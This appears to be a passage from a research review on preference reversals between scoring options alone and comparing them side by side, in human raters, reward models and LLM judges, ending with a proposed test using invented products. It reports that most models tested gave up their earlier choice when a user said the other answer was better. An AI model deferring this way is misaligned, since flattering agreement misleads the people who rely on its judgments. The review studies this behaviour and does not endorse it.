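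Ghafouri and colleagues looked in two public datasets for cases where one person had scored nearly the same material twice. In PRISM, 20% of these pairs differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale, and in PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, 36% did. One person scored the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and the model's greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers then classified 44 cases from PRISM in which someone had given very different scores to identical material. They attributed 57% to having no opinion and 32% to preferences constructed on the spot. These two percentages describe only the inconsistent cases, which the researchers sorted into categories by their own judgment.

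People are inconsistent in side-by-side comparisons too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), raters who saw the same pair of answers in a second session preferred the same one in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. People who change their minds a third of the time within one mode will sometimes seem to reverse between modes, even if the mode has no effect. In Bansal, Dang and Grover's data, human ratings and rankings picked opposite winners in 14% of 500 pairs and the same winner in 27%. In the rest, at least one method produced a tie. Ordinary disagreement between people could account for much of that 14%.

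A 75% choice rate for J can therefore arise in several ways. Every rater may lean slightly towards J, or three-quarters may firmly prefer J and the rest S. Or half may always choose J while the other half guess, picking J half the time. The reward model assigns a gap of 1.1 in each case. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on a 75% choice is defensible when it reflects a weak preference, but point out that the usual statistical models can't distinguish a weak preference from no preference.

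If the instability is random, the model should still learn the joint ranking, but with a smaller gap between the scores. Flipping 30% of the choices at random would turn 75% into 60% and shrink the gap from 1.1 to 0.4, but J would stay ahead. Wu's experiments are consistent with this. He trained reward models on a public set of 160,800 comparisons and swapped a share of the labels at random. Swapping one label in ten lowered the smaller model's accuracy by less than a percentage point. The average gap between the scores was more sensitive, halving at about 16% swapped labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the narrowest gaps did much more damage, and people are least consistent on close pairs.

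Instability is a different problem when the ratings also lean one way. In PluriHarms, the less consistent raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed those raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. They say it is still unclear whether such filtering would improve reward models.

Wu also tested whether raters would notice if their answer was changed. Fifty people compared pairs of chatbot responses. In 200 of the trials, the next page presented the response they had rejected as their choice and asked them to justify it. They didn't object in 91% of these trials. The page may also have switched people from joint to separate evaluation, since they had chosen between two responses and then saw one by itself, although Wu doesn't interpret it that way. Some of them praised the response they had rejected. They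 may have forgotten which unfamiliar text they had picked, so the result is better evidence that people hold these judgments weakly than that separate evaluation reverses them.

### Prompts that overlap

The loss argument assumes that prompts are isolated, which is often untrue. In a long conversation, a model can read its earlier responses. An agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps, may score ten job applications and then compare the best two. Models that write out their reasoning before they answer may consider alternatives that aren't in the prompt. A model asked to score one CD changer could first list what others cost and how they sound.

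Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, tested the effect of keeping earlier judgments in view. They asked models to rate how winning or losing various sums between 20 pence and £12 would feel, from −50 to 50, and fitted a curve to the ratings. The curve's exponent is 1 if the rated feeling grows in proportion to the sum and close to 0 if it barely changes. For the two models tested in all the conditions, the exponent was between 0.16 and 0.20 when each sum was in a separate prompt, between 0.34 and 0.56 when the model could see its earlier ratings, and between 0.87 and 0.98 when all the sums were in one prompt. The exponents followed the same order in a version about share prices.

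A record of earlier judgments moved the ratings only part of the way towards joint evaluation. People who judged medical programmes in sequence similarly made little use of the ones they had just seen. Ratings also varied a good deal between runs with the same record. In some they rose almost in proportion to the sum of money, and in others they hardly changed. Marks and Vollberg didn't test options that trade one attribute against another, so it is an inference that a longer context would weaken a reversal.

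Context gives a model information about its earlier answers, but it doesn't penalize the model for contradicting them. Wu calmly told fifteen models that they had chosen the answer they had in fact rejected. Nine of them almost always corrected the mistake, because their earlier response was still in the conversation. But when he reported their choice correctly and said he thought the other answer was much better, most gave way, even though they could still see their earlier response. Across the thirteen models with a clean version of this test, the median rate of giving way was 91%.

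Training on whole conversations or tasks could penalize inconsistency. A rater who reads a full transcript may mark it down for a contradiction. Whether an agent is penalized for one depends on the reward. If the only reward is for hiring a good candidate, an agent that scores the applicants inconsistently but compares the finalists well loses no reward, unless it rejects the best candidate in the scoring stage. The size of these penalties relative to the loss from a worse fit is unknown and probably varies a great deal between training methods.

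### Consistency that nobody trained for

Models may become consistent anyway, because the same parameters produce both the scores and the choices. If a model learns from comparisons that sound quality matters in a CD changer, it may well use that knowledge when it scores a single machine. Most pairs of options probably rank the same way in joint and separate evaluation, so training would mostly reward a shared method of judging, which the model might then apply to the remaining pairs.

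Models also know far more than any one person. A model that has read thousands of product reviews may know the usual range of distortion ratings, and the students who knew that range didn't reverse their preferences. On this view, a model is more like the card dealers than the collectors.

Some evidence supports this. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, gave six models a survey about how much a household would pay for cleaner water. Economic theory predicts that people will buy less at a higher price and pay more for a larger improvement or with a larger income. Two older models failed the most basic test at a household income of $75,000, while the two newest passed every test of this kind that could be scored. But the two newest diverged on convergent validity, meaning whether different ways of measuring the same value agree, which is closer to what a reversal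 tests. The title of *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) points the other way, since a model with one stable ranking shouldn't need several orderings to describe it. Researchers have already measured gaps between joint and separate evaluation in some models, including judges of recorded speech that show preferences when comparing pairs that don't appear in their scores for single recordings.

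The argument is strongest when the training data have no targets for one mode, because the loss then doesn't constrain the model's answers in that mode and shared knowledge can determine them. It is weaker when the targets conflict. If developers train a model to match the prices that uninformed students gave for one CD changer, knowing about distortion doesn't reduce the loss. The model minimizes the loss by predicting what the students would say, and it can infer from the wording of the prompt whether they saw one machine or two. A larger model should be better at this.

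### Predictions that could fail

The loss argument and the argument for unasked consistency lead to different predictions. None of the following comes from a published test.

Developers could train three copies of the same model on made-up products, one with scores and choices that agree, one with scores and choices that conflict, and one with choices only. If the loss argument is right, the copy with conflicting targets will reverse on new products of the same kind, and will do so more reliably as training continues. If that copy settles on one ranking, although separate tests show that it could learn either set of targets alone, the argument is wrong or leaves out something important. The copy trained only on choices tests the opposing view that shared parameters produce consistency. If that view is right, this copy's scores should follow its choices even though it was never trained to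 score.

A penalty for conflict should make little difference until it is nearly large enough to outweigh the worse fit that consistency requires, and the penalty needed should be larger when people's two rankings are further apart. If a tiny penalty removes even strong reversals, consistency worsens the fit much less than the invented example suggests. If a large penalty removes reversals only for the products in the training data, the model has learned exceptions for those products rather than a general habit.

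Researchers could test preference training by having users score a chatbot's answers from before and after it was trained on comparisons. Some users would see one answer and others would see two, all scoring on the same scale. The gain in scores should be larger among those who see two. If it is just as large among those who see one, the mismatch between how raters judge answers and how people use chatbots doesn't matter much in practice.

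A last test is to have a model compare J with S, then score them both in the same conversation and in a new one. The scores should be more consistent with the comparison in the same conversation. If the scores and reversals are the same in both, then seeing the alternative isn't enough to make the two rankings agree for models either, and longer conversations won't help.

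## Language models that score and compare

Developers often use one language model to judge the answers of others, either to rank models on a leaderboard or to produce training data. In pointwise scoring, the judge reads one answer and grades it, say from 1 to 5. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Pointwise scoring can also produce a winner, since the developer can take the answer with the higher score.

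Pointwise scoring resembles separate evaluation, and pairwise comparison resembles joint evaluation. But the evaluation scale also changes, from a grade to a choice. If a judge scores S above J and then picks J over S, evaluation mode is only one possible cause. The judge may also give different verdicts when asked again, or favour whichever answer comes first. The grades may be too coarse to capture a difference that shows up in a direct comparison.

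### When the lower score wins

In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) measured how often scores and comparisons conflict. They used 80 questions from MT-Bench, a common set of test questions for chatbots, and 500 harder ones drawn from real users' requests. They built about 10,800 pairs of answers from various models. Each judge scored the answers from 1 to 5 and compared each pair twice, with the order swapped. If the two comparisons gave different results, the researchers counted a tie.

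With Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, as the judge, the scores and the comparison conflicted in 23.32% of pairs. That figure is an upper limit on the rate of reversals, because Wang and colleagues count three situations as conflicts:

- The answer with the lower score wins the comparison.
- The scores differ, but the comparison is a tie.
- The scores are equal, but one answer wins the comparison.

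Only the first is a reversal. The third is bound to be common on a five-point scale, because two answers of somewhat different quality can easily both get a 4.

Their remedy addresses this coarseness. Before a model writes a score, it assigns a probability to each possible score. Suppose, for illustration, that the probabilities for two answers are as follows:

| | Score of 3 | Score of 4 | Score of 5 | Most likely score | Average score |
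|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 10% | 50% | 40% | 4 | 4.3 |
| Second answer | 40% | 50% | 10% | 4 | 3.7 |

The most likely score is the same for both answers, but the average shows which one the judge rates higher. Wang and colleagues ask for a score out of 100, take the average in this way, and convert it back to the original scale. This reduced conflicts for every judge in their main comparison:

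| Judge | Conflicts with ordinary scores | Conflicts with the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.65% | 29.15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.73% | 23.75% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.32% | 14.89% |
| GPT-4o | 27.95% | 22.60% |

With the remedy, the judge still scores each answer separately. So for the 70B model, roughly a third of the conflicts seem to have come from coarse scoring rather than from the difference between separate and joint evaluation. Averaging on the five-point scale alone lowered the conflict rate to 17.08%. The remaining conflicts include ties as well as reversals.

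DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of the 8B model retrained on the output of a reasoning model, reasons at length before it answers. Its scores and choices conflicted in 58.75% of pairs, about twice the rate of the original. Wang and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics damaged its ability to judge. One small model is weak evidence about reasoning models in general, but the result suggests that reasoning doesn't automatically make a model's scores agree with its choices.

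### The same comparison fifty times

Random variation in a model's judgments can look like a preference reversal, as it can with human raters. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) measured this variation in two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, using 29 questions with two good answers each. For each question, each model compared the two answers 50 times, in random order, and scored each answer 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10.

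On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts differed from its majority verdict on the same question. This instability was concentrated in some questions. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict all 50 times on 8 questions, but on 8 others, more than a fifth of its verdicts went against the majority. When 14% of verdicts go against the majority, two runs of the same comparison disagree about 24% of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86, if there are no ties). An experimenter who ran each method once could easily mistake such a disagreement for a reversal.

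Both judges also picked winners when they had scored the two answers almost equally. The average gap between the answers' mean scores was 0.19 points out of 10 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan argues that comparison can produce a verdict that looks decisive even when the difference between the answers is weak or non-existent.

But a small gap in scores isn't a reversal, since a judge that scores two answers 9.5 and 9.3 and picks the first is consistent. The gaps may also be real. Scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.60, so with 50 scores per answer the standard error of a gap is about 0.12, and chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.10. The answers also averaged 9.3 and 9.4, which left the judges little room to show that one was better. The experiment shows that a single comparison of closely matched answers is unreliable, but not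 whether the lower-scored answer tends to win.

Presentation order can also affect the verdict. GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict favoured answer A, which was presented first, on 21 of the 29 questions, more than expected by chance (p = .024). GPT-4.1-mini's did so on 17, which is consistent with chance. Yagubyan acknowledges that GPT-4o-mini may instead have favoured its own style, since it had written one answer in every pair.

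Reducing the randomness in how the models choose words lowered the rate of minority verdicts to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining variation to technical differences between runs, but the order of the answers still varied between runs, which may explain some of it.

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) found order effects in larger sets as well. They had Llama-3 models rank three answers, then replaced one and checked whether the other two swapped order in the ranking. When the replaced answer was shown last, the other two swapped in 10.5% of cases for the 8B model and 7.1% for the 70B model. When it was shown first, the rates were 17.0% and 13.5%. Someone testing a model for joint-separate reversals could therefore get different results depending on where each option appears. Order can't affect pointwise scores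 in the same way, because the judge sees only one answer.

### How much style counts

In their main experiment, Tripathi and colleagues tested how easily style sways each method. The judges were four Llama and Qwen models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. For each pair of MT-Bench answers, the researchers recorded which one the judge preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more accommodating, with instructions not to change the facts or fix any errors. Finally, they asked the judge again.

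The rewriting changed the winner in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the answers directly, but in about 9% when it scored them separately. The three styles had almost the same effect, and larger models were no more resistant than smaller ones.

In a second dataset, where both answers followed the instructions equally well, the scores tied in 85% to 93% of cases and the comparisons in only 2% to 7%. A tie was the right result, but scores too coarse to pick up differences would also tie often, which could explain why rewriting the answers had little effect on them. A further test makes this explanation less likely. One answer followed every formatting rule, and the other broke one, two or three. The judges could generally tell which was better with either method. After the experimenters made the worse answer more assertive, the comparisons became much less accurate, especially when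 that answer broke only one or two rules, while the scores were about as accurate as before.

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, found a similar weakness in comparisons. They used 319 pairs from LLMBar, a test set in which one answer follows the instruction and the other looks better but doesn't. In one pair, the instruction is to give an example of artificial intelligence. The first answer describes a robotic vacuum cleaner, and the second lists many uses of AI. People preferred the first answer, but GPT-3.5 picked the list because it covered more. Jeong and colleagues also tested 358 pairs of ordinary chatbot answers.

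The reported accuracy is how often the judge agreed with people. The difference in accuracy between the two methods gives the minimum number of pairs on which they disagreed. With GPT-3.5, for example, the scores were right on 167 of the 319 LLMBar pairs and the comparisons on 115. So on at least 52 pairs, the judge gave the better answer a higher score but chose the other one when comparing them.

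| Judge | LLMBar: scores right | LLMBar: comparisons right | Least number in conflict | Ordinary: scores right | Ordinary: comparisons right | Least number in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52.35% | 36.05% | 52 of 319 | 75.70% | 87.99% | 44 of 358 |
| GPT-4 | 82.76% | 77.74% | 16 of 319 | 88.55% | 95.81% | 26 of 358 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.05% | 68.03% | 32 of 319 | 91.90% | 96.09% | 15 of 358 |
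| GPT-4o | 87.77% | 85.89% | 6 of 319 | 90.22% | 93.85% | 13 of 358 |

These conflicts are the best evidence of true reversals in the studies of judges. Ties should be rare, because the scores were averages over probabilities and the comparisons had no tie option. Random variation can't fully explain GPT-3.5's conflicts, because random verdicts are right half the time and its comparisons were right only 36% of the time. But its scores were little better than chance, so it may not have had a stable ranking in separate evaluation. GPT-4o's six conflicts are too few to be strong evidence. The change from scoring to choosing may also have caused some of the conflicts.

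Comparison made judges less accurate when one answer was superficially attractive and more accurate for ordinary answers. On MT-Bench, comparison seemed to have a larger advantage. GPT-4o agreed with people 69.41% of the time when comparing answers and 52.29% of the time when scoring them. But there the judge gave whole-number scores, which often tie. On the ordinary pairs in the table, where the scores were averages, the gap was under 4 points. Coarse scoring may explain much of the difference on MT-Bench, as it did for Wang and colleagues.

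The evaluability hypothesis may explain why comparison favours style. Whether an answer follows an instruction is nearly a yes-or-no question, so a judge can assess it without seeing another answer, but judgments of fluency and thoroughness depend on what other answers look like. The polished answer would then be J and the obedient one S, as the hypothesis predicts. This is an inference, since none of these experiments measured how easily the judges could evaluate either quality.

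Jeong and colleagues suggest instead that a judge with two answers to read simplifies the task by relying on surface features, as psychologists in the 1970s found that people do when a decision is complex. This is nearly the opposite of Lemli and Landy's proposal that comparison makes people think more carefully. Jeong and colleagues read 100 explanations that a judge gave for its wrong verdicts. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described the weakness of the answer it went on to choose, but gave that weakness too little weight.

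Their remedy is for the judge to write notes on each answer separately and then compare the two with the notes in view. This raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on the LLMBar pairs from 36.05% to 54.23% and GPT-4o-mini's from 68.03% to 78.06%. GPT-4o barely improved, from 85.89% to 86.21%. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell by about three points. The method resembles Hsee and Zhang's advice to the loudspeaker salesman.

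### Published results as answers

The less-is-better effect was among the first of Hsee's results that researchers tested on a language model. In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) gave GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) the surveys from 14 of the *Many Labs 2* studies, one of which was the scarf and coat question. They ran each survey about 1,000 times. The model rated the giver of the scarf as more generous, as people do, but the effect size was 9.25 standard deviations, compared with 0.78 for the human participants.

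An effect size that large reflects the model's lack of variation more than its opinion of scarves. Effect size here is the difference between the two average ratings divided by the spread of the ratings, and different runs of GPT-3.5 gave nearly the same rating. In six of the other studies, the answers to a key question varied so little that Park and colleagues couldn't do their planned analysis. They call this the "correct answer" effect. Some of these uniform answers were also easy to change. When asked about political views, 99.6% of runs identified as conservative, but 99.3% identified as liberal when the researchers reversed the order of the options.

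The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because the model dates from 2022. It probably tested only separate evaluation, as *Many Labs 2* did. The model may also have seen descriptions of Hsee's study in its training data, so its answer could reflect the published finding.

Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested whether models copy biases from text. They ran GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B hundreds of times, each time in a new session. In one experiment, the models read that two currencies, the Tenit and the Tana, had equal value but that people preferred one of them. The models then chose between a sure payment in one currency and a lottery that paid 10 units of one currency or the other with equal probability. When the sure payment was also 10 units, the models accepted it in the preferred currency but not in the other in 37.5% of runs. When it was 5 units,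 half what the lottery would pay, they did the same in 17% of runs.

Another experiment concerned loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. The models read a made-up report of how people had responded to bets on a coin toss. When the report described cautious people, the models rejected more bets that could lose money. The number of people in the report, 43 or 10,583, made no reliable difference.

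Yechiam and Tarabeih then gave the models abstracts of real scientific papers on loss aversion. After reading the abstract that reported the strongest loss aversion, GPT-4o weighed losses about 1.79 times as heavily as gains, compared with 1.09 times when it read no abstract. The effect on Qwen was much weaker, with a weight of 1.17 after the same abstract. Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that research on biases may become a self-fulfilling prophecy for language models. However, the prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided, so the instructions also required them to rely on the abstract.

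These experiments show that models copy biases described in the prompt. The prediction that a model will reproduce reversals in the judgments it learns from depends on whether models absorb biases from training data in the same way, which these experiments don't show. But the results are a reason to avoid Hsee's own examples when testing for reversals, since a model that knows the CD-changer study might reproduce its result.

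### One ranking or several

A model may have no single ranking even when it is only comparing items. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* reports pairwise choices from seven open-weight models on four tasks: which of two jokes is funnier, which of two people a runaway car should kill, which of two US cities is larger, and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and the models saw every pair in both orders and with four wordings.

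The analysis uses a condition that any single ranking with random noise must satisfy. If a model chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, it should choose A over C at least 70% of the time. The models violated this condition more often than expected by chance, even when the wording and order stayed the same. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

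The researchers propose that such a model holds several rankings, each consistent in itself, and uses one of them for each answer. They estimated how many rankings best described each model's choices on each task. The best fit for Gemma 4 31B was one ranking for the moral dilemmas and about three for the jokes. For DeepSeek-R1 14B it was nearly five for the dilemmas, though the method was unreliable at five rankings in the researchers' own checks.

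Several rankings often predicted choices better than one, but they can't be the whole explanation. All 28 combinations of model and task broke the rule, yet for 8 of them the best estimate was a single ranking. The researchers mention that models may also break the rule because they compare items on several dimensions at once. People choosing between sound systems with three made-up attributes produced circles this way without holding several rankings. For city populations, where there is a correct order, extra rankings presumably reflect confused knowledge rather than different values.

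The models in this study didn't score anything. But if a model draws on several rankings, its score and its choice could conflict because it used a different ranking for each. Repeating both judgments many times would help distinguish this from a true reversal, in which the balance of answers should change with the evaluation mode.

### A test with invented products

None of these studies had a model value the same two options on one scale, both alone and side by side. Yechiam and Tarabeih came closest, in a follow-up in which GPT-4o answered questions about six coin-toss bets all at once instead of one at a time. GPT-4o showed evidence of copying people's behaviour only on the bet where the possible loss equalled the possible gain, so copying didn't lower the expected payoff. This suggests that seeing the bets together made the model less prone to imitation. But the model still only accepted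 or rejected each bet, so the result doesn't show whether it would rank two bets differently when it saw them together rather than separately.

Hsee's CD-changer experiment provides a better design, because it kept the scale constant and showed that information about the range of distortion ratings could remove the reversal. An experimenter could repeat it with products that don't exist, so that the model can't rely on published results or known prices. For example, the product might be an electric warmer for seed trays:

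- Warmer J has a drift rating of 140 and holds 5 trays.
- Warmer S has a drift rating of 460 and holds 20 trays.

Every prompt would explain that the drift rating measures how much the temperature varies and that lower is better. Half of the prompts would add that most warmers on the market have ratings from 90 (best) to 560 (worst). The question would always be "What is the most you would pay, in dollars?" The model would see J alone, S alone, both with J first, or both with S first, each time in a new conversation so that it could not see its earlier prices.

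Including versions with and without the range, there are eight prompts for each pair of products. Repeating each prompt 25 times would show how much the answers vary by chance. It would not show whether the result holds for other products, so the experimenter would also need many pairs, perhaps 40. That would take 8,000 requests, slightly fewer than the 8,700 in Yagubyan's main experiment.

For each pair of products, the experimenter would calculate D, the numerator of Hsee's statistic, from the average prices over the repeated runs, with joint prices averaged over both orders. The standard error of the average D is the standard deviation of the 40 D values divided by √40. An average D reliably above zero means evaluation mode changes the prices. A full reversal also requires J's lead in joint evaluation and S's lead in separate evaluation to each be reliable.

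The gap in capacity should vary across the 40 pairs. If S held 100 trays, S would probably win in both modes, and if S held 6, J probably would. A reversal can appear only between those extremes, so a test with one fixed gap could easily miss it.

| Range not stated | Range stated | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| J ahead together, S ahead alone | J ahead both ways | The model behaves like Hsee's students, and missing information explains the reversal. |
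| J ahead together, S ahead alone | The same reversal | Missing information isn't the main cause. Training on conflicting judgments is one possible explanation. |
| J ahead both ways, D near zero | J ahead both ways, D near zero | The model applies one ranking in both modes, or supplies a standard of its own. |
| Same product ahead both ways, D above zero | D near zero | Evaluation mode changes the prices, but not enough to reverse the ranking. |

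An order effect would show up as a difference between the two joint prompts. If the model offered more for whichever warmer came first, averaging the two orders would cancel most of that effect, but an experimenter who used only one order could mistake it for a reversal.

The result in the first row would not show how the reversal arises. To test Sher and McKenzie's account, the experimenter could repeat their study with the model, taking its estimates of the market's drift ratings and including them in a new conversation where it prices a single warmer. If the prices reversed depending on where the estimates came from, inference would be enough to produce the effect in models, as it was in students.

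Two additions would connect the test to the studies of judges. The first would have the model choose between the warmers instead of pricing them. If the choices favoured J much more strongly than the joint prices did, the change from scoring to choosing probably causes many of the conflicts that Wang and colleagues counted. The second would use the same prompts with Hsee's original CD changers. If the model reversed its preference on the CD changers but not on the seed warmers, it would probably be repeating a result from its training data.
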